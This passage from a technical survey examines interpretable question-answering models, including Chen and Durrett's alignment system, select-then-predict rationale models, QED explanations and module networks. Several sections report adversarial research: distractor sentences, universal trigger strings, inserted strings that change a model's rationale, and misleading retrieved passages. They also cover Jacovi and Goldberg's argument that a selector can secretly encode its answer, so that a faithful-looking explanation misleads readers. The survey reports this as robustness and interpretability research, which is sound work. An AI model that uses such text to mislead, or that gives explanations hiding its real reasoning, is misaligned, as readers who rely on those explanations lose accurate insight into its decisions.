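The fourth column shows the system without joint training or joint search. Each part of the question takes its best match, so only the match for the question phrase affects the answer. This version still scores 46.8 on addSent, 7.6 points above BERT, and considering the whole alignment adds another 3.7. So about two thirds of the improvement on addSent does not depend on adding up the matches, which is the part of the system that a reader can inspect. Chen and Durrett don't explain where the 7.6 points come from. Training BERT to match every part of the question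 may give it better vectors, even when a single match decides the answer.

Considering the whole alignment slightly lowers the score on ordinary SQuAD and Natural Questions. Chen and Durrett point out that most SQuAD questions are easy enough to answer from the question phrase's match alone. Their version of Natural Questions is similar because it includes only the paragraph containing the answer and leaves out most of the text that could mislead a model.

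The size of the lead over BERT in the table is uncertain. In a second comparison, Chen and Durrett included all questions and let standard BERT answer the ones their system could not handle. This combined system scored 47.1 on addSent's altered passages and 60.1 on addOneSent's, which reduces the lead on addSent from 11.3 points to 7.9. BERT's scores are 87.8, 39.2 and 52.6 in both comparisons. All three are unlikely to match to one decimal place on different sets of questions, so one comparison may mix scores from different sets.

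The second comparison also includes earlier systems designed to resist distractors. These scores are for the full test sets, which contain unaltered passages as well.

| System | SQuAD | addSent, full set | addOneSent, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.M-Reader | 86.6 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| KAR, which adds general knowledge | 83.5 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| Standard BERT | 87.8 | 61.8 | 70.4 |
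| Alignment system | 84.7 | 65.8 | 72.8 |

The alignment system scores highest on both sets with distractors, but its lead on addOneSent is only 0.3 points. Its drop from ordinary SQuAD is the smallest on addSent but not on addOneSent, where it drops by 11.9 points and KAR by 11.2, although the paper claims the smallest drop on both sets.

### Trigger phrases

Chen and Durrett tried another kind of attack, universal triggers. A trigger is a short, often ungrammatical string of words. Inserting it into a passage makes a model more likely to give a chosen answer, whatever the rest of the passage contains. Different triggers target different kinds of question.

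| Question type | BERT, normal passage | BERT, with trigger | Alignment, normal passage | Alignment, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who | 87.1 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| why | 76.5 | 59.7 | 75.1 | 71.3 |
| when | 90.3 | 80.9 | 88.4 | 82.8 |
| where | 84.1 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 81.4 |

The alignment system loses 2.0 to 5.6 points, while BERT loses 8.3 to 16.8. Chen and Durrett suggest that the random-looking words in a trigger align poorly with the parts of a question. But the triggers come from earlier work, so they weren't designed to fool this system. Someone who knew how the system works could look for phrases that match every part of the question at once.

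### How much declining helps

The constraints improve accuracy further but leave some questions unanswered. With the entity constraint, the system answered 60% of the questions and scored 71.4 F1 on those. The paper describes this as an 8.6-point improvement over the system without the constraint. This implies a score of 62.8 without it, which matches the result for addOneSent rather than addSent (50.5).

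At the same coverage, using the worst alignment gap to choose which questions to answer gave an even higher F1. The gap also works at other levels of coverage, and the answers with the smallest gaps are the most accurate. BERT's own confidence is a poor guide on these passages, where its most confident answers were very inaccurate. Chen and Durrett suggest that BERT is most confident when a sentence closely repeats the wording of the question, as the distractors are written to do.

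This is good evidence that the alignment scores contain useful information about errors. Whether the system should decline to answer some questions depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. If an unanswered question counts as zero, the average over all questions falls from 62.8 to about 43, because the system scores 71.4 on only 60% of them. Declining may still suit someone who can look up the unanswered questions elsewhere, but it may not suit someone who needs an answer to every question.

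Chen and Durrett designed the entity constraint after examining errors on addSent and addOneSent, then measured its benefit on passages of the same kind. The constraint might help less with distractors that keep the correct name and change something else. Even with the constraint, the score on these passages stays well below the 84.5 for ordinary SQuAD. In some of the remaining errors, no path in the graph joins the correct name to the answer. The graph links sentences only through expressions that refer to the same thing, so the system cannot follow a connection such as cause and effect from one sentence to the next.

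### What remains hidden

The design guarantees that the total is the sum of the scores shown, so a reader can work out the effect of changing a score without running the program. For example, if the score for aligning "Super Bowl 50" with "Champ Bowl" were 2 instead of 4, the distractor would have 22 points and the correct alignment would win.

It is much harder to tell what a score means. BERT reads the whole question and passage before the program computes any node vectors, so the vector for "what day" can contain information about the rest of the question. In the version that matches nodes separately, the phrase paired with the question phrase contained the answer for 85.8% of the SQuAD questions. The words "what day" alone don't identify which of several dates is correct, so their vector must also reflect which event the question is about.

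The score of 6 for "what day" in the example might therefore partly measure how well the surrounding sentence fits "Super Bowl 50", because BERT doesn't have to make the three comparisons in the table separately. This also means a reader can't predict from the table what would happen if "Champ Bowl" were changed to another name. BERT would process the altered passage from the beginning, and all the scores could change. Chen and Durrett acknowledge this problem and suggest changing the training to make the comparisons more independent. They did not test whether people could use the scores to predict the system's behaviour.

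The alignment explains the choice of sentence, but not how the second BERT model picks the answer's words from it. If the sentence contains two dates, the alignment may favour one and the second model may return the other. FRESH, a later method, also answers from selected text alone, and its final step is also a network that nobody can read directly.

Taking the answer from the matched phrase avoids the second model but lowers scores by 2.7 points on SQuAD, 3.8 on addSent and between 0.9 and 3.7 on the four other datasets (last column of the results table). This more transparent version still clearly outperforms BERT on passages with distractors and on textbooks. It scores below BERT on Natural Questions and BioASQ, so the full system's small gains on those two datasets depend on the second model, whose workings are hidden.

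### Verbs and fixed phrases

The system is better at matching nouns than verbs. In one published example, the question involves Luther's 95 Theses and the distractor is about a person called Jeff Dean. The model gives a very high score to the match between the question's verb and the distractor's verb. The locality constraint then makes "Jeff Dean" the best available match for "Luther's 95 Theses", although the two are unrelated. That match gets a low score, but not low enough to outweigh the high score for the verbs.

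Chen and Durrett conclude that the model did not learn reliable verb matches from SQuAD, and they propose a separate component or different training data for verbs. The oracle alignments may be partly responsible, because they are built from shared words and reward matching identical verbs even if the sentences describe different events. The visible scores make this weakness easy to find, but fixing it would require more training.

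The phrases are also inflexible, because the verb-role tool decides where each one begins and ends. The passage may spread the information in one question phrase over two arguments or two sentences. Chen and Durrett consider this mismatch the main difficulty with the tool, and did not find that its outright mistakes caused many errors. They suggest learning the phrase boundaries, or using an analysis made for question answering, such as the one in QED, a dataset of marked explanations. When the tool cannot analyse a question, the system falls back on standard BERT and offers no alignment.

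Matching phrases is also not enough for every question. In SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, some questions have no answer in the passage. The passage may mention everything in such a question but describe a different relation between those things, so the two can align well even though the passage doesn't answer the question.

### Distractors and later models

The BERT model in these experiments is small and old by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Other researchers have improved resistance to distractors by changing how the model is trained rather than its structure. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) slightly alters a model's word vectors during training so that it learns to handle small changes. This raised BERT's F1 by 6.4 points on addSent and 5.0 on addOneSent, but did not make the model easier to inspect. *Towards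 Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) reports better resistance after adding synthetic answers to the training data, so that training no longer treats only one span as correct for each question.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA, a 2020 encoder similar in size to BERT. It gave the exact answer span for 85.46% of ordinary SQuAD questions and 68.90% of addSent questions. After training on a mixture of ordinary and addSent examples, with an extra step to help it distinguish names, it reached 90.73% on ordinary questions and 89.89% on addSent questions.

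Those results nearly close the gap, but the model may not have become robust in general. The high scores are for the same kind of distractor that the model saw in training, and Jia and Liang had already found that a model trained on one kind can fail on another. The training mixture for one version of the model also contained 10,570 ordinary questions, exactly the number in the SQuAD development set used for testing, so some test questions may have been in the training data.

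Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also had to sort the model's errors into categories to work out why it failed. They attribute 40.4% of a smaller ELECTRA model's errors to confusion over negation. In one example, the passage says that a team was expected to win "but did not", and the model names that team as the winner. The model's output doesn't show whether the word "not" caused the error or the model chose a team name because it was near the word "win".

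Large language models still have this problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model, the largest with 405 billion parameters, did substantially worse on adversarial SQuAD and a second set of deliberately difficult questions than on ordinary SQuAD. The report shows the scores only in a graph that combines both sets, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from Jia and Liang's distractors. The models showed no such drop on deliberately tricky pairs in a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

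Edits that aren't meant to mislead models can also cause errors. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced passages with versions from Wikipedia's edit history and kept only questions whose answers were still in the text. The average effect was small, with F1 falling by less than 2% for each of the sixteen encoder models tested on SQuAD. But larger language models also struggled with the questions that the encoders got wrong after an edit, while people had almost no trouble with them.

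The type of edit made little difference, and even edits that improved the writing could cause errors. The location of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in only 34.5% of the answerable questions where models went from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 71.5% of those where they stayed right. This fits the suspicion that models depend on the wording around an answer, although the study could not show which words they had matched.

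Many current systems search for documents and give them to a language model along with the question, which creates more opportunities for distractors to enter the input. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a language model answered 35.09% of a set of medical questions correctly when the retrieved text contained the answer. Its accuracy fell to 22.81% with a passage that contradicted the answer and to 24.56% with one written to mislead. The model did poorly even when the text contained the answer, so the drop may be larger or smaller for stronger models.

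## Models that choose their evidence first and answer from it alone

The last step of Chen and Durrett's system sees only one sentence of the passage and picks the answer from it. Select-then-predict models also answer from only part of the passage, and that part serves as the explanation. They have two parts, usually both neural networks. A selector reads the question and the passage and picks a rationale. A predictor then answers from the rationale, without access to the rest of the passage.

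The reader sees the rationale and knows that the predictor received no other part of the passage. This is true however complicated the predictor is, so designers can use a network like BERT. But the reader still doesn't know how the predictor got from the rationale to the answer, or why the selector chose that text. In most of these systems the predictor also receives the whole question.

### Learning to select without marked evidence

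Most datasets include the correct answers but don't mark the evidence for them. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a selector and a predictor together using only the correct outputs. Their main test used beer reviews, where the model predicted the reviewer's star rating for appearance, smell or palate.

Let $z_t$ be 1 if word $t$ of the review is in the rationale and 0 if it isn't. Training tries to reduce this cost:

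$$\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted rating $\hat{y}$ and the real one $y$. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises each selected word, because a selector that kept the whole review would allow good predictions without explaining them. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

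The range that Lei and colleagues used includes $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$. With these values, the penalty for selecting three adjacent words in the middle of a review is 0.0009 for the words plus 0.0012 for the two switches, or 0.0021. Three separate words involve six switches, which raises the penalty to 0.0009 + 0.0036 = 0.0045, so the selector will choose them only if they improve the prediction enough to make up the difference.

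Training is awkward because the selector either includes or excludes each word, so small changes to it usually give no signal, as with the integer programs. Lei and colleagues had the selector output a probability for each word. They then used these probabilities to draw a few rationales at random, computed the loss for each, and made the ones with lower loss more likely. This method, called REINFORCE, is noisy because it tries only a few of the possible rationales, and an average review of 145 words has $2^{145}$ of them.

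In a test set where people had marked the topic of each sentence, 96.3% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that chose a similar number of words by their attention weights. The figures were 95.1% and 88.4% for smell, and 80.2% and 65.3% for palate.

These results depended on the choice of training data. People who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste too, so a comment about one helps to predict the rating of the other. To weaken this correlation, Lei and colleagues trained on reviews in which the ratings differed more than usual. Few datasets allow this, and without it a selector can choose text that predicts the answer but isn't about the question.

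### Controlling how much the selector keeps

Length penalties are hard to set. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tried a penalty that applies only when the rationale is longer than a target length. On MultiRC they set the target at 25% of the sentences, but the selector kept only 11% on average. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the target was 20% and the selector kept 4%.

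Their alternative comes from information theory. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that retains as little as possible about the input in general and as much as possible about the output. Here the compressed version has to be a set of whole sentences, so that people can read it. If $m_j$ is 1 when sentence $j$ is in the rationale $z$, the training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big[p(m_j \mid x)\,\|\,\pi\big]$$

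The first term is small when the predictor $q$ gives the correct answer $y$ a high probability. In the second term, $p(m_j \mid x)$ is the probability that the selector picks sentence $j$ after reading the input $x$, and $\pi$ is the share of sentences the designers want it to keep. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

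With $\pi = 0.25$, the penalty is zero at a selection probability of 0.25. It rises to about 0.95 at a probability of 0.9 and to about 0.14 at 0.05. This discourages the selector from keeping a sentence without good reason, but unlike a plain length penalty, it also applies a small penalty for each sentence ruled out. The average share kept was 26% on MultiRC and 22% on BoolQ, close to the targets.

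Paranjape and colleagues also found REINFORCE unstable. They replaced it with a technique that, during training, treats each choice to keep or drop a sentence as a number close to 0 or 1, so that small adjustments have an effect. Once trained, the selector keeps the highest-scoring sentences up to the target share. The F1 scores in the table are for the final true-or-false or yes-or-no answers and, unlike SQuAD's F1, do not measure word overlap.

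| Text the predictor uses | MultiRC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Selection with a length penalty and target | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| Selection with the information bottleneck | 62.1 | 65.2 |
| Selector also trained on human rationales for 25% of examples | 66.4 | 63.4 |
| Only the sentences people marked | 76.6 | 85.9 |

The bottleneck scores higher than the length penalty, though by only 0.4 points on MultiRC. In the last row, a predictor given exactly the sentences people marked does far better than one that reads everything. A short rationale therefore need not reduce accuracy, and the selectors lose points because they choose the wrong sentences.

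Training with human rationales for a quarter of the examples nearly closes the gap on MultiRC with a model that reads the full context. The paper says the same of BoolQ, but the score there is 2.2 points below the full-context model's and lower than the score without any human rationales.

### Training the two parts separately

When two networks learn together, each has to adapt to the other's mistakes. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) reports that jointly trained models tended to select either the entire text or nothing, needed a long search for good settings, and gave different results each time they were trained. On a set of short movie-review sentences, the F1 of Lei and colleagues' model ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

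Their own method, FRESH, avoids joint training:

1. Train an ordinary model on the full text, and score how important each token was to its output.
2. Turn the scores into a rationale of fixed length, such as the highest-scoring continuous stretch covering 20% of the passage. A separate network can also learn to make this selection.
3. Train a new predictor that only ever sees the rationales.

The scores in the first step can come from attention weights, gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes in each token's vector) or a post-hoc technique such as LIME. They don't have to be faithful to the first model, because the explanation FRESH offers is the text that the new predictor received. Unreliable post-hoc scores can therefore be used to build a model with a firm guarantee, although the guarantee applies only to the new predictor and not to the first model.

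On MultiRC, the best version of FRESH scored 0.67 F1 with 20% of the passage, compared with 0.68 for a model that read all of it and 0.64 for the best version of Lei and colleagues' model. That version of FRESH used gradients to select its evidence. With attention weights, FRESH scored only 0.63. On the movie-review sentences, where attention worked better, results from different runs stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

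Jain and colleagues then had people do the predictor's task. For each of 100 MultiRC items, three people read only the rationale and judged whether a proposed answer was true.

| Rationale (continuous text) | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Marked by people | 0.87 |
| FRESH | 0.69 |
| Random stretch of the same length | 0.65 |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 0.57 |

The paper concludes that FRESH's rationales are reasonably plausible. That seems fair for full-length movie reviews, where people scored 0.92 with FRESH's rationales and 0.84 with random text, but on MultiRC the lead over random text is four items out of 100. Evidence for a question often lies in two or three separate sentences, and one continuous stretch can easily miss part of it. The predictor scores about as well as people do on MultiRC, but neither can reliably judge from the selected text whether the answer is right.

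### Searching again for the missing words

A selector can also look for evidence in several rounds. The system AIR, from Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu (2020), in *Unsupervised Alignment-based Iterative Evidence Retrieval for Multi-hop Question Answering*, matches words in the query to words in each candidate sentence, picks the best sentence, and then searches again for the words that remain uncovered. For multiple-choice questions, the query is the question plus one of the options, and AIR collects evidence for every option separately. The score of a sentence $P$ for a query $Q$ is

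$$s(Q,P) = \sum_i \mathrm{idf}(q_i)\,\max_k \cos(q_i, p_k)$$

For each query word $q_i$, AIR finds the most similar word $p_k$ in the sentence, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It multiplies that similarity by a weight, idf, which is higher for rarer words, and adds up the results. The vectors come from GloVe, a fixed list with one vector per word. Each similarity therefore depends only on the two words, unlike Chen and Durrett's alignment scores, where BERT may have mixed in information from the rest of the question.

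One question is what exposure to oxygen and water can cause iron to do, and the correct option is "turn orange on the surface". The table compares three sentences, with invented similarities, all weights set to 1, and common words left out.

| Query word | "Dissolved oxygen in water usually causes the oxidation of iron" | "Iron rusts in the presence of oxygen and water" | "When iron combines with oxygen it turns orange" |
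|---|---|---|---|
| exposure | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| oxygen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| water | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| cause | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| iron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| turn | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| orange | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| surface | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First search | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Second search | already chosen | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The first search picks the sentence about oxidation. AIR treats a query word as covered if its similarity to a word in a chosen sentence is above 0.95, so it removes "oxygen", "water", "cause" and "iron". The second search uses only the remaining words, "exposure", "turn", "orange" and "surface", and the sentence about turning orange ranks first. Taking the top two sentences from the first search would have added the one about rust, which repeats much of the first sentence and doesn't mention the colour.

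AIR stops when it has covered every query word or when a new sentence covers no more of them. If only a few query words remain uncovered, it also adds words from the sentences it has found to the query, to help it reach facts that share no words with the question. Yadav and colleagues report that AIR chose the two sentences here for this question, and they describe its choice as imperfect but relevant. People had marked different sentences, including the one about rust.

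The chosen sentences then go to a predictor that uses RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. It judged every option correctly for 29.3% of MultiRC's development questions, compared with 28.7% when RoBERTa read the whole passage and 25.9% when it read the top two sentences from a single search. AIR's selector needed no training, but its choices matched the sentences people marked slightly better than those of a RoBERTa selector trained on such markings (64.2 against 62.5 F1).

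Running AIR five times from different first sentences and pooling the results raised accuracy further, to 36.3% on the MultiRC test set. But the explanation became longer and less focused. With just two runs, the precision of the selected evidence fell from 66.2% to 50.4%.

### Does selection protect against distractors?

If the selector leaves out a misleading sentence, that sentence never reaches the predictor. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this on five tasks: SQuAD, MultiRC, checking claims against Wikipedia text, and rating beer and hotel reviews. They added one sentence to each input. For SQuAD they used Jia and Liang's addOneSent distractors, and for MultiRC they made the sentence in a similar way, by changing words in the question and the answer. The scores below are averages of the results with the sentence at the start and at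 the end of the passage.

| Model | SQuAD F1 | SQuAD with distractor | MultiRC accuracy | MultiRC with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with the full passage | 87.2 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| Information-bottleneck selector | 77.1 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| SPECTRA | 65.5 | 45.5 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Information-bottleneck selector trained on marked evidence | 86.5 | 56.5 | 68.7 | 63.7 |

SPECTRA is a 2021 model whose selector chooses a rationale by solving a small optimisation problem with a length limit, instead of drawing one at random. On SQuAD, distractors lower the scores of the two selectors trained without marked evidence by about 20 points and that of full-passage BERT by 28, but BERT starts far enough ahead to still score highest. On MultiRC, the selectors' scores barely fall and end just above BERT's. Their scores also had less room to fall there, since always giving the more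 common answer scores 54.8.

The bottleneck model's F1 on SQuAD depends heavily on the distractor's position. It falls from 77.1 to 72.1 when the distractor is at the end of the passage, and to 40.9 when it is at the start. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model has learned where answers tend to appear. On hotel reviews, the selectors did worse than the full-text model because they could not ignore words like "dirty", even in a sentence about a car.

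Training on marked evidence raises ordinary scores but makes the model more sensitive to distractors. On MultiRC, the selector trained this way included the distractor in its rationale 58.7% of the time, compared with 35.8% without such training. On SQuAD, adding a distractor hardly changed the selector's agreement with the sentence containing the answer (99.5 before and 97.8 after), yet F1 fell by 30 points. The selector evidently kept the right sentence, so the predictor must have found the wrong answer in other text it received.

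Chen and colleagues reduced the bottleneck model's drop by adding random Wikipedia sentences to the training passages and training the selector to reject them. The drop shrank from 1.8 points to 0.3 on MultiRC and from 5.2 to 0.6 on the claim-checking task, although the random sentences looked nothing like the distractors. They did not report this test for SQuAD.

### Changing the rationale but not the answer

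An attack can also target the explanation. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for strings of words that would change the rationale as much as possible without changing the prediction. They inserted 25 tokens into each text, in five groups of five. The search needs access to the model's internal numbers, but strings found for one model also worked on others, though less well.

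An experiment with the SPECTRA model on beer reviews shows how separate the two kinds of attack are. Agreement here means overlap between the evidence the model chose and the evidence people marked.

| Inserted text | Accuracy | Agreement with human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Strings aimed at the rationale | 91.7 → 91.1 | 38.6 → 26.9 |
| Chen and colleagues' distractors | 91.1 → 76.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 |

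Someone who monitored only accuracy would miss the first attack. In one MultiRC example, the question is where a Mr. Steadman went to get a newspaper. The proposed answer is the grocery store, but according to the passage he went to the printing office. After Zhang and colleagues inserted strings such as "another first first part another", the bottleneck model still correctly rejected the grocery store, but it gave a different rationale. They judged that in 42.6% of the affected MultiRC examples for this model, the new rationale contained text that merely correlates with the answer.

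Training on altered examples, which is meant to keep predictions stable, did not make rationales on MultiRC much more stable. Neither a stronger encoder nor training on human rationales solved the problem in the wider set of tests.

These rationales are still faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor received the new text and nothing else from the passage. But if a predictor gives the same correct answer from the relevant sentence and from unrelated words, its answer may not depend on the evidence in the way a reader would assume. With only two possible answers, it could be relying on the question, a general tendency to answer "false", or some signal in the selection itself.

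### When the selection gives away the answer

Jacovi and Goldberg generalized the last of these possibilities into an objection in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021). They argue that because the selector reads the whole input, it can work out the answer itself and encode it in its choice of text.

Suppose the selector judges whether a proposed answer is true, then always picks the first sentence of the passage for "true" and a later one for "false". The predictor can learn this code and answer correctly without using the sentences' content. The guarantee still holds, since the predictor used only the sentence shown, but the reader learns nothing about why the proposed answer is true or false. A sufficiency test cannot detect this, because the predictor always gives the same answer from the rationale alone.

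A less extreme version would be harder to notice. A selector might weigh ten positive and eight negative remarks in a review, classify the review as positive, and pass the predictor a single phrase of praise. The phrase would look like a good reason, but the selector would already have made the decision by weighing the remarks, and the explanation would not show that step. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people take a highlighted phrase to be the reason for a decision, and that an explanation misleads them if the phrase played some other part, even if it correctly shows what the predictor read.

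It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit the pattern. In 57.0% of the affected beer reviews for one model, the rationale shifted towards commas, full stops and other tokens with no useful meaning, even though the predictions stayed the same. But the attack was designed to produce such cases, and a predictor could also get them right by favouring the more common label.

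Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Check what was left out.** *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a design with an extra network that tries to predict the answer from the unselected text. Training pushes the selector to leave nothing useful behind, so it can't pick commas and ignore the evidence. In a related version the selector openly predicts the answer before choosing the rationale.
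- **Tie the two parts together in training.** Some models use a single encoder for both parts, and others let them learn at different speeds so that the predictor doesn't adapt to a poor selector. Zhang and colleagues' attack still changed the rationales of both kinds.
- **Train the parts separately, as in FRESH.** The two networks then have no chance to develop a code together. The importance scores still come from a model that has learned to predict the answer, though, so the choice of text can reflect that model's conclusion, and the new predictor can learn to recognise it.
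- **Keep the correct answers away from the selector.** AIR's selector never learns from them. It sees a proposed answer, but it searches for support for the wrong options just as it does for the right one, so its choice has no learned way of signalling which is correct.
- **Reverse the order.** Jacovi and Goldberg suggest predicting from the full text first, then selecting evidence, and then checking that the evidence alone leads to the same answer.

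The last proposal gives up the guarantee that the model used only the text shown. In exchange, it accurately presents the text as something found after the model's decision that is enough to support it. Whether that is better depends on what the reader needs. For example, a reader who wants to be certain that a model ignored a person's gender needs the selection to come first, and needs to know that the selector did not use gender when choosing.

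### Selecting passages before writing an answer

The models so far choose among fixed answers or pick a span. A large language model writes its answer in full sentences, and each sentence may need different evidence. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues adapted the design to this setting in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024). Their method has three steps:

1. Select short segments from the source documents.
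2. Group and order the segments, with one group for each sentence of the planned answer.
3. Write the sentences one at a time, each from its own group.

The selected segments then serve as citations for the sentence. The model chooses them before it writes the sentence, rather than adding citations as it writes. This also makes the citations more precise, so a reader can check a few phrases instead of a whole document.

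Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method on long answers to questions and on summaries of several documents. Its citations were shorter than those of the comparison systems, while text quality and citation accuracy stayed about the same or improved. People also needed less time to check the facts. The drawbacks are that the system has to select and plan before it can write, and that a fact the selection misses is unlikely to reach the answer.

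The guarantee is weaker than for a true-or-false classifier. Even if the model receives only the selected segments, it can add facts it learned in training. For example, it might write a sentence giving the date and stadium of Super Bowl 50 but cite a segment that mentions only the date. A reader can catch this by comparing the sentence with the cited segment, which is easier when the segment is short. But if a claim agrees with the segment, the reader can't tell whether the model took it from there or from its training.

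## Models trained to output an explanation: QED and module networks

The systems described so far compute their answers from matches or sentences that a reader can see. A designer can also train a model to output an explanation with its answer, or build it from small networks named after reasoning steps. Both approaches produce something that looks like reasoning, but the model may have reached its answer differently.

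### What a QED explanation contains

Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, proposed a format for explaining answers found in a passage. One of their questions is "how many seats in university of michigan stadium". The passage describes Michigan Stadium in a few sentences and ends, "Its official capacity is 107,601." The explanation takes four steps:

1. An annotator picks one sentence that answers the question once its pronouns are clear. This is the last sentence.
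2. The annotator marks the answer, "107,601".
3. The annotator links phrases that refer to the same thing, here "university of michigan stadium" in the question and "Its" in the sentence.
4. A program replaces the linked phrases with X. This leaves "how many seats in X" and "X's official capacity is 107,601".

The last step shows entailment, meaning that the statement about capacity must imply an answer to the question about seats, whatever X is.

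The links often require more than matching words. In a sample of 100 links, only 12 joined identically worded phrases. Sometimes the passage omits the phrase. One question asks who won season 11 of America's Got Talent, but in the passage's sentence Grace VanderWaal appears only as "the winner", so the annotator links the name of the show to an implied "of America's Got Talent season 11".

Three of the researchers annotated 8,991 examples from Natural Questions, spending about two minutes on each. About 10% had no correct answer in the passage. Of the rest, 77% had a valid QED explanation, and the others typically needed more than one sentence. On 100 examples that all three annotated, they agreed 73.9% of the time on which of these categories applied. When two annotators both gave an explanation, their links agreed with an F1 of 84.1.

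### Two outputs from one model

The journal version of *QED* (2021) reports results for two models. SpanBERT, a variant of BERT with 320 million parameters, reads the question and passage once, and separate scoring layers then pick the answer and the links. T5, a text-generating model with 11 billion parameters, outputs either an answer or an explanation, depending on a marker in its input. Every passage in the test contained the answer.

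| Model | Training | Answer accuracy | F1 for links |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | Answers only | 73.0 | |
| SpanBERT | Answers and explanations | 74.5 | 62.5 |
| T5 | Answers only | 78.9 | |
| T5 | Answers and explanations | 79.2 | 59.1 |

When the researchers supplied the correct answer and asked only for the explanation, SpanBERT had an F1 of 64.6 for links and T5 had 64.3. A SpanBERT model trained on general coreference data, without any QED examples, scored 35.9.

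Neither model uses the links to find the answer. Suppose SpanBERT picks 107,601 because the question starts with "how many" and the passage contains no other number in digits. SpanBERT's other output can still link "Its" to the stadium, and a reader would assume that the answer depended on which stadium the sentence was about. If the passage also gave the capacity of a second stadium, the model might give the wrong number next to the same correct link. SpanBERT's supporting sentence is the one containing its first link, so it doesn't have to contain the answer.

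Training on explanations raised answer accuracy by 1.5 points for SpanBERT and 0.3 for T5. The shared network may have learned something useful about reference from the annotations, but the gain doesn't show that it uses the links when answering. T5 answers more questions correctly than SpanBERT even though its links are slightly less accurate, which would be surprising if good answers depended on good links.

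In the 2020 version of the QED paper, Lamm and colleagues call an explanation faithful if changing it changes the answer accordingly. They say that their own models do not guarantee faithfulness, and they leave faithful QED models to future work.

### Whether the format helps people

The same researchers tested whether QED explanations help people notice wrong answers. They collected 50 wrong answers that a BERT model gave confidently even though the passage contained no answer, and 50 correct answers from passages where the model had not been confident enough to answer. 354 native English speakers in the United States each judged about 41 questions. One group saw only the highlighted answer, another also saw the supporting sentence, and a third saw the links as well.

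The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, instead of taking them from a model, to imitate a hypothetical system that reasons in QED's steps. For a wrong answer, they marked the phrases that would have to refer to the same thing if the answer were right. In one case, they linked the White House to a State Capitol building. They told participants that the system was wrong about half the time. They also told the two groups who saw explanations that the system had used the highlighted text to find its answer.

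| Participants saw | Accuracy, all answers (%) | Correct answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.5 | 90.4 | 44.3 |
| Answer and sentence | 69.7 | 92.4 | 47.1 |
| Answer, sentence and links | 70.2 | 90.6 | 49.7 |

The full explanation helped people recognise wrong answers, with a 1.5% chance of no real improvement according to a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and questions. For the sentence alone, that chance was 8%. But the sentence alone produced 2.2 of the 2.7 points gained in overall accuracy. Adding the links improved accuracy on wrong answers by a further 2.6 points but lowered it on correct ones by 1.8. People in all three groups were too trusting, accepting roughly 71% of the answers.

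The paper presents the study as evidence of what a faithful system could offer. However, the BERT model that produced the wrong answers had not used any of these links. The explanations therefore helped people without being faithful to the model, probably by directing them to the phrases worth checking. A trained model's links would contain many more mistakes than the handmade ones and might help less.

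### A question as a program

A module network translates a question into a short program and runs each step with a separate small network, called a module. *Neural Module Networks* (2015) introduced the design for questions about images. *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset with questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic.

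One DROP question is "How many yards was the longest field goal?" The passage describes an American football game with field goals of 31, 38 and 39 yards, and also a touchdown pass of 40 yards. A network called the parser reads the question and writes the program `find-num(find-max-num(find))`, which runs from the inside out:

1. `find` looks for passage words that match "field goal" and gives each word in the passage a probability. Ideally these cover all three field goals and nothing else.
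2. `find-max-num` looks up the number belonging to each one and shifts the probability to the largest.
3. `find-num` outputs that number, 39.

A reader can inspect the probabilities after each step. In `find`, the probability of passage word $j$ is

$$P_j = \sum_i Q_i A_{ij}$$

where $Q_i$ is the weight that the parser puts on question word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ measures how well that word matches passage word $j$. BERT supplies the vectors for computing these matches.

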